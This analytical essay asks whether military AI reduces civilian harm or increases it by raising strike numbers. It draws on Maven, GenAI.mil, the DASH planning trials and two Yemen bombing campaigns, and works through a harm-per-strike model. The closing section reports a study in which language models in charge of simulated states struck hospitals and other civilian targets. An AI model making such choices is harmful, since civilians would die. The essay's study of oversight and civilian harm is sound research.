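# Does military AI reduce harm by automating routine work, or increase it by adding capability?

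## The two claims and the terms they use

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. It includes software that answers email, predicts when an engine will fail, searches drone video for vehicles and proposes targets for attack. Supporters say it does tedious work for people and leaves them more time to exercise judgment. Critics say it lets forces strike more often and faster than anyone can check, so harm rises unless people keep real control.

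The Associated Press reported both descriptions of military AI in a single article in May 2026. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, the top enlisted official of US Special Operations Command, saw AI handling administrative tasks and freeing up operators. Melissa Johnson, the command's head of purchasing, wanted it to reduce "the cognitive workload on mundane tasks" and said it should enhance an operator's judgement, not replace it. A Pentagon official who spoke anonymously, however, said the work aims to produce battlefield tools that speed up strikes by helping troops identify targets faster. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said both accounts are true.

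Both claims can be true of the same tool. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to turn top secret intelligence into a version with a lower classification within seconds. The bots automated dull clerical work and also made the intelligence easier to share with drone operators.

Supporters argue that AI can reduce harm by giving military staff more time for analysis. Modern forces collect far more data than their staff can read, and people who spend the day searching for records have little time left to think about them. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first director of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington,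 quotes him as saying that 97 percent of the time went to gathering data and 3 percent to analysing it. This is an insider's recollection, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, software that gathers the data could multiply the time for analysis. More analysis should then mean fewer wrong targets and fewer dead civilians. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports much the same reasoning from Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesperson for US Central Command, which runs American operations against Iran. He said AI did the first screening of incoming data, so analysts could concentrate on verification.

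Critics answer that a commander can spend the saved hour on the next target instead of on checking. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how speed can then hurt civilians, who may face more attacks in a short period or be attacked before anyone has discovered that they are there. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same worry about pace at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

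Few of these critics ask armed forces to give up the tools, but they insist that people stay engaged and be able to refuse. Human review in the full sense meets this condition. It means that a person checks a machine's output and has the time, information and authority to reject it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that people need the authority to question or override a recommendation, above all when time is short. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, takes a similar position in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. It grants that well-designed tools may help to reduce civilian harm, but warns against a user who launches an attack on the software's output alone and so serves as a "human rubber stamp". War on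 the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (2026) goes further, arguing that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it.

Supporters say they accept the condition. Palantir, the data company that makes the Pentagon's main targeting software, says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). So hardly anyone in this argument defends attacks that no person has approved. The two camps disagree about questions of fact, namely how the saved time is used and whether the person who approves a strike is really able to refuse it.

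### Whose harm counts

Civilian harm means death, injury or loss that military operations cause to civilians. Supporters of military AI promise that it will reduce this harm, while critics expect more of it.

Harm also includes harm to friendly forces. Toner told AP that commanders want to avoid friendly fire and wrongly identified targets as well as civilian casualties, and thought the public underestimates how cautiously the US military treats new technology. Remarks by Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, partly support this. He could imagine AI determining what to hit one day, but only once people are confident that it delivers violence only where they intend. The ICRC says faster operations endanger combatants too, because speed raises the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

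Overworked staff come last, though the special operations officials talked most about their workload. Relieving tired analysts is worthwhile in itself. It may also matter for civilians, because people under stress are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps in which armed forces find a possible target, check it, approve an attack, carry it out and assess the result. Armed forces divide the cycle in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases, and AI has a different role in each.

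1. Commanders set the goals that the attacks should serve. AI gives little direct help here so far, though wargames that use it may shape the goals indirectly.
2. Staff identify possible targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Software already nominates and ranks targets, for instance by flagging a person whose pattern of life resembles that of earlier suspects. Developers also offer large language models (AI models trained mainly on text that can summarise, answer questions and draft plans) to help plan an attack or choose a munition. Some commentators think that software could improve estimates of civilian harm at this point, for example by mapping critical infrastructure.
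3. Forces carry out the mission: they find the target again, confirm it and attack. Software can track a target's position, show which weapons are available, and compare courses of action, which are proposed plans for carrying out a military task.
4. Staff assess what the attack did. AI can help to judge the damage and to write the report afterwards.

In real operations, the listed phases overlap, and people sometimes go back a step. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have begun well before. An officer who approves a strike chooses among targets that a person or software has already ranked, and never sees the ones left out. Examining only the approval therefore misses much of what AI has changed.

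### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that sorts data or makes recommendations while a person makes the decision. It may describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do or recommend an action, and it can be used in any phase of the cycle. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It is used only in the third phase and need not contain AI; some people, for example, class landmines as autonomous weapons.

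An autonomous weapon and a decision-support system can both mistake a civilian for a fighter, but the results differ. The weapon attacks unless something stops it, whereas the decision-support system, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, leads to harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it. The safeguards therefore differ too. Before launching an autonomous weapon, people limit the types of target it can attack and where and how long it can operate, and they may keep a switch to turn it off. With a decision-support system, safety depends almost entirely on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

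In practice, the same hardware can be decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. An operator who habitually approves every recommendation also turns a decision-support system into something close to an autonomous weapon. That is why Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 human rights groups, objects to decision support as well. According to Manson, it calls the line between recommending a strike and carrying it out "dangerously thin".

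### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform, built mainly by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone imagery. The platform combines feeds from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports on one map. It uses computer vision, which is software that detects and labels objects in images or video, to draw a yellow box around a possible target. People review the labels. In public demonstrations described by CSIS, a user picks a target and compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same interface. Large language models let users ask questions in plain English and help them develop courses of action.

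CSIS conclude that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. There is good evidence for the speed. Their support for the rigour is that the interface lets people validate the labels, but this doesn't show how well people validate them.

The American military's Maven platform had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. It also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Supply clerks and targeting officers now use the same platform, so an outsider can't tell from its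 name alone which of the two claims applies.

A tool's original purpose does not determine how it will be used. Assaad and Dorsey note that Maven started as a tool for analysing video, and that operators experimented with it and turned it to targeting. They call this "intention creep". Anyone about to approve a harmless-looking tool therefore has reason to ask what else its users could do with it.

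### The attacker's three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to an attack whether or not software helped prepare it. Three of its duties matter most to this question.

Distinction is the duty to aim attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The relevant error is misidentification, which means treating a civilian person or object as a military target.

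Proportionality applies to attacks on military targets. Such an attack can still kill people nearby, which is called incidental harm. The attacker must weigh the expected incidental harm against the military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive.

Precautions are the practical steps for carrying out the other two duties. An attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, verify the target, and do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, including by choosing a different weapon or method. Of the three duties, this one most clearly depends on how much time the attacker has.

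People are responsible for all three. Software may estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and the ICRC notes that some states already compute such estimates, but a commander must still decide whether the attack is lawful. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) warns in a policy note that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a numerical calculation. A program can produce a figure for expected deaths, but military advantage has no unit, so a commander with only one number may come to treat it as the whole judgement.

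### Why nobody can test a claim about "AI"

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey the systems armed forces use or may soon use, from office chatbots to target nomination software, autonomous weapons and drone swarms. They argue that a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. A language model that summarises regulations may replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning. Software that predicts repairs may learn too little about the worst failures, because the data is often lost with the aircraft. Facial recognition can be biased by how people look. A program that transcribes radio traffic doesn't have this bias, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspect. A false match by software that nominates targets can lead to a strike.

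No study could therefore show whether "AI reduces civilian harm" is true or false. Results from a document search tool, for example, are not evidence about target nomination, or vice versa. Wood and colleagues cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Electricity also has too many uses for a study to determine whether it makes war more harmful.

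To be checkable, a claim has to name the software, the task, the step in the targeting cycle, what the reviewer can do, and how people did the job before. The type of software alone is not quite enough. Wood and colleagues concede that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets may make the same mistake, with the same inaccuracy, but differ in what their output is for. They leave out the circumstances of use for reasons of length, though they grant that these usually matter more than the system itself.

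For example, one claim might be that computer vision that labels vehicles in drone video gives a team of ten more time to check each target before approval. The rival claim would be that the same team, using the same software, sends more targets forward each day and spends less time on each. Both claims could be tested against the team's own logs.

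## Weighing harm per strike against the number of strikes

A targeting team's logs may bear out both claims at once. With new software the team might make fewer mistakes per target and also send more targets forward. To find out whether civilians gain or lose, someone has to multiply:

Total harm = number of strikes × harm per strike

Harm per strike is the average civilian harm that one strike causes. It combines the harm from misidentification with the incidental harm from strikes on real military targets. For deaths alone:

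Harm per strike = (chance of misidentification × deaths when it happens) + (chance of a correct target × incidental deaths)

Suppose a force without AI carries out 50 strikes in a month. It misidentifies the target in 4 percent of them, or two strikes, each of which kills 10 civilians. The other 48 strikes hit real military targets and kill an average of 0.5 civilians each. The total is 20 plus 24, or 44 civilian deaths, which is 0.88 per strike.

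The force then buys software that halves both the error rate and the incidental deaths. Expected civilian deaths per strike fall to (0.02 × 10) + (0.98 × 0.25), which is 0.445. If the force still carries out 50 strikes a month, about 22 civilians die, 22 fewer than before. If it carries out 500, about 222 die, five times as many as before. Monthly deaths match the earlier total at about 99 strikes.

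When harm per strike halves, the number of strikes can roughly double before civilians are worse off. A tenfold rise in strikes would need a 90 percent fall in harm per strike to keep total harm from rising. Better identification alone could not achieve that here, because 500 strikes at 0.25 incidental deaths each would kill 125 people even if the force never again misidentified a target. A buyer who knows only how accurately a product identifies targets therefore can't tell whether it will reduce civilian deaths.

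There are reasons to expect harm per strike to fall. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and an analyst who can see more sources on one screen is more likely to notice that civilians are using a building. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties* reports that Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also thinks AI could help armed forces reduce them.

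Harm per strike may not stay low as the number of strikes grows, so a test result from a month with few strikes is poor evidence about a month with many. Commanders probably attack the clearest and most valuable targets first, so analysts may know less about the 500th target, or it may be in a more crowded street. Each target may also get less checking. If the error rate and the incidental deaths both returned to their old levels, the 500 strikes in the example would kill 440 people.

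Tech Policy Press points out that armed forces assess proportionality strike by strike, so 1,000 strikes in a day could each pass the test and together kill thousands of civilians. The law doesn't require anyone to add up those deaths, so an official who wants to know the total has to ask for it separately.

### Three uses of saved time

A second invented example shows where the extra strikes might come from. Ten analysts work eight hours a day. Each target takes six hours of gathering data and two hours of checking, so the team completes ten targets a day. Software then cuts the gathering to one hour. The commander can now do one of three things, or mix them:

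- keep to ten targets a day and give each one seven hours of checking
- keep the two hours of checking and complete about 27 targets a day
- keep both the ten targets and the two hours, and move six of the ten analysts to other work

More checking lowers harm per strike if the extra hours find errors, while more targets raise the number of strikes. A smaller team changes neither at first, but it leaves no spare analysts when the pace picks up. A commander who has already given up six analysts can't easily go back to seven hours of checking.

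Officials' accounts mostly describe higher output and smaller teams. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the agency that runs Project Maven, said that a targeting team of 20 people had outperformed the cell of 2,000 that worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Both statements appear in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), an investigation by a British group that monitors civilian casualties. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That would leave no time to look for a second source, though Whitworth was describing what the system can do, and a real team may work far more slowly.

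Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds (Defense One, 2026). Defense One saw the benefit as moving faster than an enemy can react. That benefit disappears if the planners spend the saved hours on checking. The outlet also took the strike on a girls' school in Iran as a sign that targeting had become too fast for people to validate.

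On the other side, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said in Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that a human checks the result of every step that involves AI. She didn't say how long the checks take or how often the checker rejects a result. Those two figures, together with the number of targets and the size of the team before and after the software arrived, would show how the team used any time the software saved.

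### Does efficiency lead to more strikes?

Critics of AI targeting argue that if software makes targets easier to find, forces will strike more of them. Finding targets used to take a great deal of labour, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes whole organisational structures devoted to it. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed a similar effect in 1865. Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. HCSS adds that software which weakens a commander's judgement does more damage when it works at speed and scale.

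The language used to describe strikes may increase their number. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) argues that phrases such as "surgical strikes" and "precision targeting" affect how people justify violence and come to find it normal. If so, a real fall in harm per strike could lead to more strikes, because an official who believes strikes have become clean may approve one they would once have refused.

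One reply is that war increases the pace of strikes, and militaries use more software in response. Moore's account fits this. Central Command had tested Maven in exercises for a year, and moved it into real operations after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and the tempo rose. Strikes and software use would then rise together because the war caused both.

Another reply is that a strike needs aircraft, munitions, money and permission as well as a target. A force with bombs for 60 strikes will carry out 60, however many targets its software finds, and in the first example above that would still mean fewer deaths than before. This reply is good for a force that is short of weapons, but weaker for one that already has more weapons than targets or is buying cheap drones in bulk. So the efficiency argument doesn't hold everywhere, and a commander can check whether it holds for their force by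 asking what has been limiting the number of strikes. If it is analysts' time, faster software will probably mean more strikes.

### When more strikes could still mean less harm

Even when the number of strikes rises sharply, the total for AI-assisted strikes may mislead, because some of them may replace cruder attacks, such as shelling a district when nobody knows which house the mortar is in. In the first invented example, the 450 extra strikes add about 178 deaths. If each of them replaced an attack that would have killed 0.4 civilians or more, the software would have done no net harm. To test this, an analyst needs records of all attacks in the campaign, including artillery and ground assaults, to see whether other attacks fell as AI-assisted strikes rose.

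Supporters can also argue that a faster campaign ends sooner. If the faster campaign causes 222 deaths a month and the slower one 44, the faster one has to finish in about a fifth of the time to cause the same total number of deaths. Whether it does is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how long the war would have lasted otherwise. Analysts can at least check whether the fighting stopped when the strikes did, and whether the enemy gave up what the campaign was meant to take from it.

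Saving soldiers' lives is a different kind of benefit. A review in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, of Manson's book on Project Maven says that this was the main aim of the project's founders and that they seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties. Protecting soldiers and protecting civilians often go together, since bad intelligence in Afghanistan had killed both Americans and civilians. The two aims conflict when striking at once would make troops safer but waiting would make civilians safer. The benefit to soldiers can be measured by comparing friendly casualties on similar missions with and without the software. These casualties should be counted separately from civilian ones, because a combined total hides a decision about how much risk to move from one group to the other.

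Finally, targets may run out. If the enemy has only 80 launchers and depots, software that finds them all leads to 80 strikes and about 36 deaths, fewer than the original 44. This objection is strong when the enemy is small and its equipment is fixed. But commanders can add to the list by widening the definition of a target, from launchers to the officers who command them and then to the officers' houses. Counting strikes by type of target over time, along with the number of civilian deaths that commanders were willing to accept for each type, would test whether this has happened.

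### Two bombing campaigns in Yemen

The United States has bombed the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital and north-west, in two campaigns. Operation Poseidon Archer, which President Biden ordered and Britain joined, ran from January 2024 to January 2025. President Trump's Operation Rough Rider ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025. Both campaigns targeted the same enemy in the same country, so comparing them is a useful test of the formula, but only if "strike" means the same thing in both.

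One published figure fails that test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026) gives 930 American strikes for the period up to January 2025. Yemen Monitor's *Houthi Leader Claims 106 Killed, 314 Injured in US Airstrikes in 2024* reports that the Houthis' leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, gave almost the same number, 931 raids, in a televised speech. ACLED, an American organisation that records armed conflict, counted 305 strikes in the same year. The Houthis may have been counting individual bombs and missiles, according to the Associated Press's *New US airstrike campaign targeting Yemen's Houthi rebels more intense than last* (2025), and they have exaggerated before.

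The number of deaths per strike depends heavily on what counts as a strike. The Yemen Data Project, a non-profit that tracks air attacks on the country, recorded 339 American strikes in Rough Rider, an apparent fall of nearly two-thirds from 931. But its *Methodology* treats everything that hits one location within about an hour as a single incident. For the first four years of the earlier Saudi-led air war, its records allow for anything from 19,511 to 45,563 individual air strikes. The same number of deaths in that war could therefore produce rates per strike that differ by a factor of more than two.

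ACLED's *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025) counts both American campaigns in the same way. It found 461 strike events in Rough Rider, 47 percent more than in Poseidon Archer, which implies about 313 for the earlier campaign. Its death figures include fighters, but there are several rival counts of civilian deaths alone. The Yemen Data Project uses open sources and generally records the lowest number reported. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) is based on site visits and 59 interviews. Airwars analysed open-source claims of harm, and Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025) reported the Airwars total. The Pentagon also has its own count.

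| Count | Poseidon Archer | Rough Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Strike events (ACLED) | about 313 | 461 |
| All deaths, fighters included (ACLED) | 35 | 515 |
| Strikes (Yemen Data Project) | fewer than 339 | 339 |
| Civilian deaths (Yemen Data Project) | 21 | at least 238 |
| Civilian deaths (Mwatana for Human Rights) | 5 | 208 |
| Civilian deaths (Airwars, in Middle East Eye) | no comparable figure | at least 224 |
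| Civilian deaths (Pentagon) | none acknowledged | 153 |

By ACLED's count, strikes rose about 1.5-fold and deaths per strike about tenfold, from 0.11 to 1.12, so total deaths rose about 15-fold. The Yemen Data Project's count of civilian deaths rose 11-fold. If strikes rose as much as ACLED found, civilian deaths per strike rose nearly eightfold. The exact multiple is uncertain. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* divides ACLED's 515 deaths into 384 Houthi fighters and 131 civilians, a civilian count well below the other independent ones, and Houthi fighters often wear no uniform. The Pentagon's 153 comes from only three attacks, and The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reported that another 15 were still under review. But in every source that covers both campaigns, harm per strike rose far more than the number of strikes.

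Two attacks account for much of the increase. On 17 April 2025, American forces hit the fuel port of Ras Isa and killed 84 civilians. Less than two weeks later, they hit a detention centre for African migrants and killed 68. If the Yemen Data Project's total includes all of these deaths, the two attacks caused nearly two-thirds of the civilian deaths in Rough Rider. Without them, the average falls from 0.70 civilian deaths per strike to about 0.26, which is still roughly four times the average in Poseidon Archer.

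The strike on the detention centre looks like a case of misidentification. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Red Cross officials had routinely visited the centre and that Central Command should have known it was off-limits. It belonged on a no-strike list, which records sites, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack. At Ras Isa, by contrast, the forces evidently hit the place they had aimed at. Of the 84 people killed, 49 worked at the port and several drove trucks, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), which called the attack an apparent war crime. Software that recognised the port perfectly would not have saved them, because somebody had decided that a working fuel port was an acceptable target.

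Such decisions changed between the two campaigns. Under Biden, the White House approved each attack, and the strikes concentrated on mobile launchers and later on infrastructure, the Associated Press reported. Under Trump, Central Command could attack at will, and it targeted Houthi leaders and bombed city neighbourhoods. Amnesty International USA noted that the administration had also loosened limits on commanders' authority to order strikes and had dismissed senior military lawyers. ACLED attributes the higher death toll to looser rules of engagement and the pursuit of leaders. At least 30 of the strike events targeted leaders. They mostly hit homes, private vehicles, gatherings and government buildings, and the only leaders they reportedly killed were mid-ranking officers. Widening the target list in this way weakens the hope that targets will run out.

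The pace probably also made each strike more dangerous. Wes Bryant, a former chief of civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told Airwars that the usual precautions were nearly impossible in such an intense campaign over crowded cities with little intelligence from the ground. The administration had also begun cutting the staff who work on protecting civilians.

Yemen also offers little support for the idea that heavier bombing saves lives by ending a war early. Rough Rider lasted less than two months, and the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone. But killing as many civilians at Poseidon Archer's rate would have taken more than 11 years. The Houthis went on attacking Israel, and by July 2026 Saudi Arabia was bombing them again.

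The Yemen campaign with the low death toll was already using AI, which Moore said in February 2024 had helped to find rocket launchers there, so the two campaigns can't be read as a comparison of before and after AI. This is modest evidence for the supporters' side that AI can help find targets in a campaign that kills few civilians, at least when the targets are launchers and the White House approves each attack. When the rules and targets changed, deaths per strike rose roughly eight to ten times, by the Yemen Data Project's and ACLED's figures. A change that large would make it hard to detect the halving attributed to software in the first invented example.

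Measuring harm per strike separately for AI-assisted strikes would require a record of which strikes used AI, and the US military may not have one. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on a night when, by Moore's account, algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. A military spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication AI had been used in that strike, then that there was "no way of knowing".

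## Automating paperwork, logistics and planning

GenAI.mil, the American military's most widely used AI tool, has no direct part in strikes. It gives troops, civilian staff and contractors at the Pentagon access to commercial chatbots (Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok). It is meant to reduce drudge work, according to DefenseScoop (2026). When it opened in December 2025, the Pentagon had only about 80,000 AI users. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the platform by September 2026, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number. The 1.7 million figure may have been out of date, because the Pentagon had already given it in August.

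### Office work and supply

Most of the work being automated is writing. Early users praised GenAI.mil for producing memos, slides and award packages, though some doubted that it could do much more, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) describes a larger task, in which nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. This traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

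Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described similar savings in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) that cut one cyber job from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

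These savings are probably real, but all the figures come from officials who want more people to use the tools, and none includes error counts from before and after the tools were adopted. BGR reports that some officials worried about false outputs and that some service members disliked the platform's use of stored Google search results. The Army was more cautious with Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. It answers from a curated collection of approved guidance, which makes a wrong answer easier to trace.

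The Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil cover users, agents and hours saved, but not harm to civilians or anyone else. Any effect on civilians is probably small and would be hard to trace, because the time a clerk saves can affect a strike only indirectly, through several other people's work. A commander could more easily count the mistakes in finished documents and record how staff used the time they saved. If intelligence staff used it to check targets, that would be some evidence for supporters' claim that automating routine work reduces harm.

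Supply work has a more direct effect on what a force can do. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes the American military's supplies, handles roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). It is preparing its data so that software can predict shortages. Some weapon parts take two to five years to arrive, so a good forecast could keep aircraft flying that would otherwise be grounded, though whether civilians benefit depends on how those aircraft are used.

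Military Times reports that Pentagon and OpenAI officials don't intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat. But the department is developing other AI for combat on classified networks, and Harper quotes a plan to put the most advanced commercial models on secret and top secret networks. Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026) quotes an official who says special operations units already use generative AI "heavily" to allocate resources and deploy forces, and are "delving" into tactical uses. People who learn to trust a chatbot with travel forms may soon have a similar one on a network that carries targeting information.

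### Secret intelligence for drone crews

The AI bots that Lieutenant General Conley described to Congress show how much a clerical job can matter in combat. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the bots get a "secret" version of top secret intelligence about Iranian threats to the crews of aircraft and Reaper attack drones in two to three seconds, instead of the 20 to 30 minutes it took without them. Epic Fury is the American name for the operation against Iran.

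Conley said data indicated that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. This is plausible, because a warning about an air-defence missile is of little use after half an hour. But he gave no number, and Iran had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers by then. Nobody outside the command can tell how many more would have been lost without the tool, because there is no count of similar flights that did not have it.

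The speed came partly from people no longer handling every item. Conley put humans "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the flow and can step in. They might not catch the software leaving out a threat, which would endanger the crew, or including a detail that reveals how the United States got the information, which would endanger the source.

Conley also praised the Reapers for destroying hundreds of targets in the same operation. A tool that protects drones keeps them available for strikes, so it can raise the number of strikes even though it doesn't select targets. It could also lower harm per strike, if crews who are less worried about their drone being shot down watch a target for longer. Seck's article has no figures on either effect.

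### The DASH planning trials

In planning, routine work and lethal capability are hard to separate. Staff officers spend much of their time calculating fuel, distance and timing. Software does this tedious work well, and the result may be a plan for an attack.

The US Air Force tested AI on this work in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The second, DASH-2, took place in Las Vegas in July. Six companies and one military team each had about two weeks to build a tool that recommends the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. The developers first watched crews do the job unaided. Final demonstrations compared people working with and without the tools.

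Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon). Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI made ten in about eight seconds.

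Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The official account nevertheless says the software was about as accurate as people, which is possible because people also make bad plans. One tool reached 70 percent validity, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. This suggests that developers can fix such tools quickly, but also that one overlooked setting can invalidate a fifth of the output.

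Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours, so nobody could check them as fast as the software makes them. In practice a commander would look at the few that the software ranks highest, so the ranking matters more than the number of solutions. If the ranking rewards speed and the chance of destroying the target, a slower option that spares the house next door may rank 200th, where nobody will see it. The programme was meant to help overworked planners, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed it, also claimed that it would add capability. He said the output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", which means running several targeting cycles at once.

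In September 2025, DASH-3 moved from single weapons to whole courses of action. Seven teams again built tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

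The gap is large enough to take seriously, but Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use. The human planners had about 20 pages to read and remember, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Most knew air operations but faced problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. A fairer test would give experienced joint planners the same cleaned data, or give the software the unprocessed material that a real headquarters receives.

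The experiment also covered only the making of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who started out sceptical and came to trust the tools more, made a more modest claim than the 97 percent figure suggests. She called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions" and thought them a good foundation for a planner to build on.

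The judges scored whether plans were viable, meaning that they could work with the fuel, time and forces available. The published results don't include estimates of how many civilians each plan would have killed, which is their main limitation for assessing civilian harm. The attack on Ras Isa was evidently viable in this sense, and it killed 84 civilians. The Air Force could add an estimate of civilian harm to the scoring of a future DASH and report whether the faster plans were also more dangerous to civilians.

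### How often language models choose civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whom language models would attack when put in command of imaginary countries. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns, starting with an aerial crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The study ran 30 simulations per model, ten for each region.

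On every turn, each country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half the menu was peaceful or stopped short of a strike. The other half consisted of five strikes on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and ports, that serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall then measured four things:

- the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation
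- the average number of strikes on dual-use targets per simulation
- the average expected deaths per strike on either kind
- the expected deaths from the worst such strike in each simulation, averaged over the simulations

The expected deaths for each target came from three real attacks of the same type. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210.

All three models attacked civilians, LLaMA in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable. Strikes on dual-use targets were far more common, at about 15 to 17 per simulation for every model. Expected deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the crisis to 27.7 in the last five.

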